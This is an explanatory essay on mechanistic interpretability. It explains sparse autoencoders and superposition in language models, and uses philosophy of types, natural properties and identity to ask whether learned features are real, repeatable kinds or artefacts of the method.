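# Whether neural-network features are determinate types or only patterns in particular activations

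## Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

In research on neural networks, a feature is anything a researcher claims a network represents or computes with, such as plural nouns, text in French or a famous bridge. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations and not only from its outputs, describe those computations in terms of features. The AI company Anthropic, for example, reported a Golden Gate Bridge feature in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. This sounds as if the feature is a part of the model, but the observations behind the report were a long series of numbers, each from one input on one occasion.

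### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives; each adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

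$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The running sum *h* is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

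An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one text position during one run. If the word "bridge" occurs in two sentences, it has two activations at any given layer, and these usually differ because attention has mixed in information from different contexts. A 1,000-token document in a 50-layer model yields 50,000 residual-stream activations, counting one per layer and position. Each activation is a particular that occurs once, unlike the network's weights, which stay the same from run to run.

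Neurons are inside the MLP. The MLP multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the longer list is a neuron. The MLP then multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the width of the stream.

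The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the neuron axes matter to the computation, and researchers say that the MLP has a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, and rotating all the matrices connected to it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect that coordinate 300 of the stream, taken alone, means anything.

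### Reading a property off a direction

If the coordinates are arbitrary, meaning has to lie along other directions. A direction is a line through activation space, which a researcher specifies with a vector *φ* of length one. The researcher reads an activation along it by taking the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For the activation (3, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the reading is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Plurality "can be read off" a direction if, over many activations, the readings are high when the token is a plural noun and low when it is a singular one.

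The classic examples come from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a direction for gender, and adding that difference to the vector for "king" gives a vector near "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites this result, along with the many neurons that respond to a recognisable property, as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept as a direction. On this view, an activation's component along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the output towards the concept.

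Barez and colleagues separate two strengths of the hypothesis. The weak version holds that some concepts have such directions, and there is plenty of support for it. The strong version holds that every concept is best represented this way, so that a whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i .$$

Researchers have found representations that do not fit the strong version, including some that need several dimensions at once. A linearly represented feature can still be a complicated function of the text, as whether a text is in French is of its letters. Linearity concerns only the last step, from the feature's value to the activation. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers must therefore decide what to count as the features before they can call a representation linear.

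### Why researchers train dictionaries

Some neurons come close to the simplest arrangement, one neuron per feature, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who knows only that the second neuron is active learns little about the input.

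According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, a reading along one picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is also present. If features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, this interference is rare and a nonlinear function can filter much of it out.

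*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example of the trade-off. Two independent features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number, the first minus the second. A positive value means that the first is present and a negative value means that the second is, so two ReLUs can recover both. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens in one input in 400 if each feature occurs in 5% of inputs. A linear readout recovers at most half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

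Small networks can learn arrangements like this in training. Elhage and colleagues trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

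The evidence for superposition in large models is indirect. Superposition predicts polysemantic neurons, but other things produce them too. Shi and colleagues note that if two features are at right angles to each other but turned 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons. Bricken and colleagues found another cause when they tried to build networks without superposition. Suppose a network has one on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8; if it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in language models as a hypothesis, and some researchers have recently argued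 that most neurons are less polysemantic than it implies.

If the meaningful directions outnumber the neurons and do not line up with them, researchers have to search for the directions without a list to check their results against. Bricken and colleagues therefore used dictionary learning, an older technique from signal processing and neuroscience. It looks for a large set of vectors such that any data point can be rebuilt from only a few of them.

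### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its full set of directions is its dictionary, and each numbered entry of the dictionary is a latent. The SAE does two things to an activation *x*. The encoder computes a value for each latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

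$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $W_e$ holds the encoder weights, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets, $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent *i*, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the sum of the latent values, which drives most of them to zero. Researchers choose the weight of this penalty, λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that a high λ loses information and a low one leaves too many latents active to interpret. Researchers also fix the length of each decoder direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without setting more latents to zero,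 by shrinking every latent value and lengthening every direction to compensate.

A dictionary of three directions in a plane is small enough to work through by hand. In this example the directions are 120 degrees apart, as in one of Shi and colleagues' examples: $d_1$ = (1, 0), $d_2$ = (−0.5, 0.866) and $d_3$ = (−0.5, −0.866). The offsets are zero, and the encoder uses the same three vectors.

To encode the activation (2, 0), the SAE takes its dot products with the three directions, which are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negatives to zero, leaving the latent values (2, 0, 0). Decoding gives 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. Lowering the first latent value to 1.95 would reduce the loss to 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, so the penalty makes the best latent value smaller than the one that reconstructs the activation exactly. Researchers call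 this shrinkage, and some later designs avoid it. A top-k SAE, for instance, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latent values.

An activation that mixes directions is harder to reconstruct. Two parts of $d_1$ and one part of $d_2$ make the activation (1.5, 0.866). Its dot products with the three directions are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the latent values are (1.5, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1.5, 0). $d_2$ is missing from the reconstruction, and the squared error is 0.75. A more basic difficulty is that the three directions sum to zero, so 3, 2 and 1 parts of them make exactly the same activation as 2, 1 and 0 parts. The activation alone therefore does not determine which combination to use. The second has a lower loss only because the loss penalises larger totals.

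Real dictionaries are far larger, and the encoder has its own weights. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, focusing on a dictionary with 4,096 latents. They chose an SAE over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms partly because they worried that a stronger method might extract features the model itself can't use. The loss doesn't include any concepts or words, or the effect of a latent on the model's output. A person or another model assigns labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" after training, by looking at what a latent responds to.

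### Four things called a feature

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four uses of "feature": an individual neuron, a linear direction, a dictionary element and a circuit component. A circuit is a part of the network's graph of computations that produces some behaviour, such as identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) similarly classifies what different methods are meant to explain. The one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues shows how much the four kinds of feature differ.

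| Use of "feature" | Kind of object | What picks it out | Number in the one-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One coordinate of an MLP layer | The network's own design | 512 |
| Linear direction | A line through activation space | Geometry, plus a property of interest | Unlimited |
| Dictionary element | A latent in a second network | A training run of an SAE | 512 to 131,072, by dictionary |
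| Circuit component | A node in a graph of causal links | A behaviour and a choice of possible nodes | Varies with the behaviour |

Deleting an SAE removes its latents but leaves the neurons and every direction in activation space intact. Retraining the SAE from a different random start can yield a substantially different dictionary, even though the neurons haven't changed. A latent that belongs to the circuit for one behaviour may also play no part in the circuit for another, although the latent itself is the same.

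Each SAE latent has two directions, one for encoding and one for decoding. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the decoding direction as the feature because the encoder has to tell inputs apart, so its weights may reflect more than the signal of interest. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) instead uses "feature" only for the unit in the SAE's wide layer.

People switch between these uses. Anthropic introduced its features to the public as concepts that activate when the model reads relevant text, and then described the bridge feature as a specific combination of neurons. Many models and people can share a concept, but a combination of neurons belongs to one network.

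Formal definitions do not resolve the difficulty, because they disagree about what makes something a feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the activations, or of some learned representation of them, and treat whether it means anything as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues count a structure in activation space as a feature of a concept only if it predicts the concept's presence and causally affects its expression. A random direction meets the first definition but almost certainly not the second. Elhage and colleagues had earlier tried three definitions based on the input: any function of it, any property of it that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with the last but called it slightly circular and declined to commit to it.

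Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, and they left the matter open. In every experiment, researchers read or edit particular activations in particular runs, but they draw conclusions about something repeatable that the network has. The question is whether a feature is a type, a repeatable kind with its own identity conditions, or a class of instances grouped by the method and the researcher.

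## What it would mean for a feature to be a type

The distinction between types and instances comes from the study of words. Suppose someone writes the note "Remember: homework, homework, homework". It contains two words if repetitions do not count and four if they do. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, uses this example to introduce a distinction that the American philosopher C. S. Peirce drew in 1906. The word "homework" is a type, and each inscription of it is an instance. (Philosophers usually call the instances "tokens", but in work on language models a token is a piece of text.)

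Some statements are true of a type but of none of its instances. "The" is the most common word in English, although no single inscription is common. Interpretability papers contain many such statements. A latent may be active on one token in ten thousand, but a single activation has no frequency. Liebesman argues that it is very hard to rephrase all such statements as statements about instances. For example, "'Color' starts with a c" seems to mean that every instance of the word starts with a c, but a child who spells it with a k has still written that word.

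The child's spelling shows that a type can have faulty instances. Whether a latent can have them depends on what the type is. If the SAE's encoder defines the type, every activation the encoder gives a positive value is an instance, so the latent cannot misfire. If the type is something in the network that the latent only detects, the latent can fire when that thing is absent or fail to fire when it is present. Researchers who speak of a latent's false positives assume that the type is something in the network, whether or not they say what it is.

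Types also differ from sets in that a type could have had more instances than it does, while a set could not have had different members. If Anthropic had run Claude on one more document about San Francisco, the Golden Gate Bridge latent might have had a few more instances, but it would still have been the same latent.

### Four levels of sameness

That latent is a good case for testing the distinction because its discoverers described it in detail. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and the bridge latent is number 31,164,353 in the largest. Someone who speaks of "the same feature" here could be making any of four comparisons.

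The lowest level is a single value at one text position. For example, one document mentions trying to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, and the encoder gives the latent a high value there. That value is one instance, and running the model on the same sentence again would produce a second, even if the two values were equal.

The next level is one latent across many inputs. The bridge latent's strongest activations are almost all at references to the bridge, and its weaker ones include references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 of these activations fit the label, and the strong ones all fit well. The latent also had the highest average activation of any latent over the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. It responded to pictures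 of the bridge too, although the SAE was trained only on text.

All these instances have at least one thing in common: the same formula gives each a positive value. It is unclear whether the weakest instances share anything more with the rest. Templeton and colleagues list several explanations for the activations at other landmarks. The model may use activation strength to represent confidence, or it may respond weakly to related ideas. The dictionary may have separated the features badly, other features may interfere, or the label may be slightly wrong. The landmarks are proper instances of a broader type if the label is wrong, but faulty instances of a narrow type if the cause is interference.

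Comparing features across dictionaries of the same network is harder. In the 1-million-latent dictionary, one latent responds to popular tourist attractions, including the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge. The same dictionary has a San Francisco latent, which corresponds to two latents in the 4-million dictionary and eleven narrower ones in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. We cannot use the encoders to decide whether latent 31,164,353 is the same feature as the tourist latent, the San Francisco latent, or neither, because each encoder's formula applies only to its own dictionary.

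Dictionary size also affects whether a concept gets a latent. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with *N* working latents has roughly an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in *N* tokens. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million working latents. But a model may have a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

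The widest comparison is across layers, training checkpoints and models. The 2024 study examined one layer of one released model, so its evidence for "Claude has a bridge feature" covers only a small part of what that phrase claims. Direction can't identify the same feature in different models, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. In a rotated copy of Claude, the bridge direction might be at right angles to the original, but the copy would handle the bridge exactly as before. If the two models share a feature, it is because of what activates it and what it does.

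A shared label doesn't settle whether two features are of the same type either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, the thing in the world that the information is about. Latents labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" in two models may share a content and still be different kinds of vehicle, just as a postcard and a road map can both show the bridge.

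### A type for every direction

A single latent is a type, but only in a sense that is very easy to satisfy. The encoder's weights and offset determine, for every possible activation, whether the latent is active, including for activations no one has yet observed. But a randomly chosen direction and threshold also define a type, whose instances are all the activations whose projection onto that direction exceeds the threshold. This type is as exact and repeatable as any latent, and there are infinitely many others like it.

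In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction in BERT, an early language model from Google, often seemed to share a pattern. For each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, they collected the ten sentences that activated it most strongly, and two annotators looked for a pattern in each set. Both annotators found one for 80% of the neurons and 82% of the random directions, compared with 14% of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences.

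The patterns also changed with the data. The top sentences for neuron 221 in data from Quora, a question-and-answer site, were questions about the meaning of songs. In data from Wikipedia, they were accounts of dated events, such as an air battle in 1940. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest out in almost any direction therefore tend to come from the same region and have something in common, and different datasets occupy different regions. The samples were small, but they show that a recognisable pattern among top examples is weak evidence for a feature.

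Whole dictionaries show a milder version of the effect. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with ones whose encoder or decoder is frozen at random initial values. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, the language model's predictions were only modestly worse with the frozen versions. On a test of how well five latents together reveal a given property, the frozen SAEs trailed by 3–8%. Shi and colleagues note that tests of control over a specific task can tell trained dictionaries from frozen ones. But many of the usual scores would be fairly good even if the network made no use of the directions.

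### Natural properties and identity conditions

The philosopher David Lewis (1983) described this kind of abundance in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, where he counts any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous. Being golden or wooden is a property, and so is being owned by Fred. Lewis writes that properties "carve reality at the joints – and everywhere else as well". Because any class counts, any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or utterly unlike.

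Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble one another for that reason, and the property affects what they can cause. Naturalness comes in degrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis seems to have held that a property is more natural the more simply it can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Defining a cat or a pencil in terms of fundamental physics would take a long definition, but defining a random assortment of objects would take a much longer one. So the bridge feature could be reasonably natural without being a basic component of a network.

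In the abundant sense, every class of activations is a type. The more substantive claim is that a few of these classes are natural, meaning that their instances resemble one another in a way that affects the network's computation, whether or not any researcher has grouped them together.

Naturalness does not settle whether two candidates are the same type. W. V. Quine raised this kind of question in *On What There Is* (1948), in a passage that the website Aphelis quotes. He imagines a possible fat man and a possible bald man in the same doorway, and asks whether they are one possible man or two. There seems to be no answer, and Quine, whose slogan was "no entity without identity", doubted that it makes sense to talk of entities for which such questions have no answer.

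Greimann (2018), in *Are Quine's criteria of adequacy for individuations unduly restrictive?*, shows that the slogan can mean several things. It can require a procedure for deciding every case, facts that settle every case even if no one can discover them, or only a clear statement of what sameness would consist in. Greimann argues that Quine meant the last. Calling features determinate adds the claim that the facts settle every case. A researcher might therefore believe that features are determinate without having a reliable way to tell them apart.

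Quine's demand applies to words we use for counting. Someone can understand "water" by learning what counts as water, but understanding "apple" also requires knowing how to tell one apple from two. Researchers use "feature" like "apple" when they say a model has millions of features. Yet Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained, and wondered whether finding all of them was the right way to frame the aim.

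A criterion for when two features are the same would have to refer to inputs, outputs and activations, not to other features. Defining two features as the same if the same features activate them and they activate the same features would be circular, because the definition relies on the notion it should explain. Quine made the same objection to Donald Davidson's proposal that events are identical if they have the same causes and the same effects, since causes and effects are themselves events.

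Greimann thinks that Quine's standard is too strict, because even Quine's favoured entities fail it. Desks and cats have vague boundaries, and the usual criterion for sets already relies on the notion of membership. He concludes that there is no real difference between entities with and without identity. That conclusion seems too strong for features. People can count the desks in a room despite their vague edges, but there is real doubt about whether a model has one San Francisco feature or eleven.

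### Three tests

These ideas suggest three tests, each a matter of degree, for whether a feature is a type in the stronger sense.

There should be clear conditions for sameness. Researchers often compare latents by cosine similarity, the dot product of their two unit-length directions, and count them as the same above some threshold such as 0.9. This may be good evidence of sameness, but it cannot be what sameness is. If A is the same feature as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Yet A can have a similarity of 0.9 to B, and B of 0.9 to C, while A's similarity to C is only

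$$\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1 = 2(0.9)^2 - 1 = 0.62 .$$

A feature should also be independent of the method used to find it. If the type belongs to the network, researchers should find the same classes when they change the random start, dictionary size, training objective or set of texts. Differences such as the numbering of the latents or the scale of their values do not matter. This independence does not require a network to have one true decomposition, which Williams and colleagues doubt it has. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without supposing that only one of these levels is correct, and the useful level depends on what they want to explain. But biologists who study cells still find the same ones with different microscopes.

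Finally, a feature should support prediction in new cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" is the standard illustration. Something is grue if it was first examined before a certain date and found to be green, or if it was not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but only "green" gives the right prediction for emeralds first examined later. "Grue" picks out a property in the abundant sense, and Lewis uses it as an example of one that does not make its instances alike. For features, the new cases include other languages, other datasets and edits to the activations. On Shi and colleagues' scale for grading claims about features, the strongest claim requires an account that predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to.

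A random direction does very well on sameness within one layer of one network, where two vectors are either equal or not. It does badly on the rest, because no other method would arrive at it and a description based on one dataset may fail on the next. The bridge latent does well on prediction, since a dictionary trained only on text picked out a direction that also responded to pictures. However, Templeton and colleagues chose it partly because it was easy to interpret, so it is not a typical latent. It is also less clearly independent of the method, because separately trained dictionaries agree only in part.

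### Hard cases

Some pairs of latents have nearly parallel directions, so it is hard to say whether they are one feature or two. Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge gives (1, 0.2), while every mention of Alcatraz, the prison island nearby, gives (1, −0.2). At least three dictionaries could describe these activations. The table compares the dictionaries for either activation, with λ = 0.1, zero offsets and no shrinkage.

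| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | Sum of latent values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco (1, 0) | 0.04 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Bridge and Alcatraz, along (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) | 0 | 1.02 | 0.102 |
| San Francisco (1, 0), bridge (0, 1), Alcatraz (0, −1) | 0 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

The dictionary with two latents has the lowest loss. Its latents never fire together, but their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92, so a researcher who identifies features by direction will be inclined to merge them, while one who identifies features by their instances will keep them separate. The activations are the same in all three rows, whether the dictionary contains one latent, two or three. How later layers use the activations could decide between the dictionaries. If nothing downstream responds to the second coordinate, the network treats the bridge and Alcatraz alike, and the split exists only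 in the dictionary. If something does respond to it, the network distinguishes them, but it may also have a shared San Francisco feature.

The loss can favour splitting a feature even when the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, Makelov and colleagues also found a two-valued property of names in a sentence spread over at least ten latents, most of which fired on separate groups of prompts with no evident theme. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have distinct roles in the network.

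Latents can also divide up the instances of a type in odd ways. In the small open model Gemma-2-2B, one latent detects words that begin with S but does not activate on "short", which has its own latent. When researchers switched off the "short" latent at that word, the model's preference for the correct first letter fell sharply, while switching off any other latent had little effect. The "short" latent had absorbed the information about the first letter. If "begins with S" is a type in this network, neither latent matches it.

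The second kind of hard case is the same direction appearing in two layers. Suppose that dictionaries for layers 20 and 30 contain exactly the same vector. This may happen because what one layer writes to the residual stream can persist through many others. But sharing a vector isn't enough to make them the same feature. Liebesman discusses the letters c-a-r, which spell one word in English and an unrelated word, meaning "because", in French. Which word an inscription belongs to depends on the language around it, not just its shape. Similarly, the vector's effects may differ between layers, because only some of the parts of the network that can read it after layer 20 can still read it after layer 30. A layer in between may also copy the information into a new direction, which then has the same role but a different vector.

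The number of bridge latents depends on the tool used to find them. Ten dictionaries for ten layers could give ten bridge latents, while a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that takes activations from several layers at once, could give a single latent with a separate decoder direction for each layer. According to Shi and colleagues, researchers have found crosscoder latents with substantial directions in most layers. We would expect this if single features extend across layers, as Templeton and colleagues suspected many do, but it does not prove that they do.

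Fine-tuning, which is further training to adjust a finished model's behaviour, raises the question of whether a latent survives a change in the network. A researcher can apply the old SAE to the new activations, but the latent is then the same by definition, even if it now responds to something else. If the researcher trains a new SAE instead, the two dictionaries need matching, which brings back the problem with thresholds. A crosscoder can read both versions of the model together, and a latent whose direction vector is close to zero in one version seems to exist only in the other. According to Shi and colleagues, later work traced some of these apparently exclusive latents to the crosscoder's training objective but did not estimate how many. A crosscoder trained with a revised objective still isolated the difference in behaviour that the researchers expected, so at least that difference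 did not depend on the original objective.

One could also identify features by their history. The word "doubt" was once spelled "dout", and it remained the same word because speakers kept passing it on. Fine-tuning changes a network in small steps, so a researcher could in principle follow a latent from one checkpoint to the next. But if a San Francisco feature gradually split into a bridge feature and an Alcatraz feature, both would continue it equally well. They could not both be identical to it without being identical to each other.

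Two separately trained models have no shared history to trace, so a feature can be common to both only by playing the same role in each. Lewis similarly holds that all who suffer pain have in common being in some state that plays the role of pain, though presumably not the same state in every case. He denies that playing such a role is one of the sparse universals that explain why things resemble one another. If he is right, a bridge feature common to Claude and a rival model would be less natural than the particular state that plays the role in either one.

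## Whether separately trained dictionaries find the same features

To test whether features depend on the method used to find them, researchers can train separate dictionaries on the same activations. Several groups have done so, varying the dictionary's size, random starting values or design, and found that the features partly matched. How to interpret this result depends on how far the activations could determine a single set of features.

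### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence could determine it. Joshi and colleagues apply this idea from statistics to interpretability. They define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can distinguish. A quantity is identifiable up to an equivalence class if the evidence determines which class is correct but not which hypothesis within it. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, and only a magnet can distinguish them.

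An equivalence class of dictionaries is harmless if its members differ only in the order and scale of their latents, so identifiability theorems usually guarantee recovery "up to permutation and scaling". The harmful case is underspecification, where several dictionaries fit the evidence but describe the network differently.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguish three requirements that people often confuse. A dictionary is unique if no variant of it would do as well, complete if it includes every feature, and atomic if none of its entries breaks down into smaller ones. They call a set of units canonical if it meets all three. A dictionary can meet one requirement and fail another. For example, a list of every object in a scene may be complete but not atomic, because each object breaks down into a colour and a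 shape.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, propose five other requirements for a dictionary. No two latents may represent the same concept, no latent may represent two concepts, the latents must cover all the concepts, every latent must be used, and only a few may be active at once. They point out that a dictionary with too few latents must omit or merge concepts, and one with too many must have idle or redundant latents. But the right number of latents depends on a list of concepts that somebody has already fixed. Zhang and Wang do not require uniqueness, and two quite different dictionaries can each meet all five requirements relative to its own concepts.

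### Four objects and two dictionaries

For example, suppose a network represents four objects in two dimensions. The first coordinate is 1 for blue and −1 for red, and the second is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, so the activations are the four points (±1, ±1).

One dictionary has a latent for each property: blue (1, 0), red (−1, 0), square (0, 1) and circle (0, −1). Another has a latent for each object, with unit-length directions along the diagonals, so the blue-square latent is (0.71, 0.71). Both have four latents and reconstruct every point exactly. With λ = 0.1, their losses on a blue square are as follows.

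| Dictionary | Reconstruction of a blue square | Active latents | Sum of values | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties | 1 × blue + 1 × square | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Objects | √2 × blue square | 1 | 1.41 | 0.141 |

The other three objects give the same figures, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary of objects. Rotating the four property directions together by any angle gives another dictionary that reconstructs every point exactly. Among all these dictionaries, the penalty is lowest when the directions point at the objects and highest when they point at the colours and shapes.

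Suppose that two networks produce these same four activations but use them differently. In the first, one later neuron responds to the first coordinate and promotes the word "blue", while another responds to the second and promotes "square". In the second network, a later neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 for the blue square and 0 for the other three objects, so this network responds to an object rather than to separate properties. An SAE trained on the activations will give the same result for both networks, because its loss does not depend on how the activations are used later.

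Which dictionary the penalty favours depends on the data. Suppose some inputs show a colour or a shape alone, giving points such as (1, 0). The property dictionary needs a summed value of only 1 for these, while the object dictionary still needs 1.41, divided between two latents. Once such inputs make up more than about 59% of the data, the penalty favours the property dictionary. This can happen without any change to the network's weights.

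### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues tested completeness using eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They copied latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the effect on reconstruction. If reconstruction improves, the latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. In those cases, the researchers swapped the overlapping latents instead of adding new ones.

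Trying every combination would take too long, so the latents were sorted by cosine similarity. A latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. When that latent was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE.

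The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and there is no evidence that the largest is complete. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 for 768 latents to 1.14 for 98,304. Shi and colleagues caution that the similarities form a continuous range, so where to draw the line between novel and familiar latents is partly a choice.

The familiar latents may not be atomic. Some result from feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary it became three latents, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Larger dictionaries do more than split latents, however. Leask and colleagues also found latents in larger dictionaries that resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a blue-square latent would resemble both blue and square.

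To look for such compositions, they trained an SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its 2,304 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled latents in ordinary SAEs of a similar size.

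This is good evidence that the directions in a large dictionary share structure, but weaker evidence that the network represents Einstein by combining those parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it left much of the difference between latents unexplained. As Shi and colleagues note, the test used only the decoder weights, without any activations or interventions. The meta-SAE also has its own sparsity constraint, so its parts may be no more atomic than the latents it decomposed.

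### Absorption and hedging

The sparsity penalty can also cause a latent not to fire on some inputs that have its feature, while a narrower latent fires instead. Researchers call this absorption. For example, the "begins with S" latent doesn't fire on "short". Shi and colleagues present a construction by Chanin and colleagues that shows how absorption can reduce the penalty.

Let "begins with S" be the direction (1, 0) and let "short" add (0, 1) to it, so that most S words give (1, 0) and "short" gives (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions activates both latents on "short", and their activations sum to 2. If the S latent is instead inactive on "short" and the other latent's direction tilts to (0.71, 0.71), the reconstruction is still perfect, but the sum falls to 1.41. This is the same reduction as for the blue square, and it happens for the same reason.

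The construction shows that absorption can lower the loss, but it doesn't show that training always leads to absorption. In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues measured average absorption rates of up to about 35% on first-letter spelling. The rates were higher in wider dictionaries, and they depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand.

Hedging is the opposite fault and comes from having too few latents. Suppose every text in a set mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, which contributes (1, 0) to the activation, and half of them also mention fog, which adds (0, 1). An SAE with one latent and no offsets could represent the bridge perfectly and ignore the fog, with an average squared error of 0.5. Tilting the latent to about (0.85, 0.53) reduces the error to 0.19. The latent then responds to a blend of bridge and fog, although their directions in the activations are at right angles.

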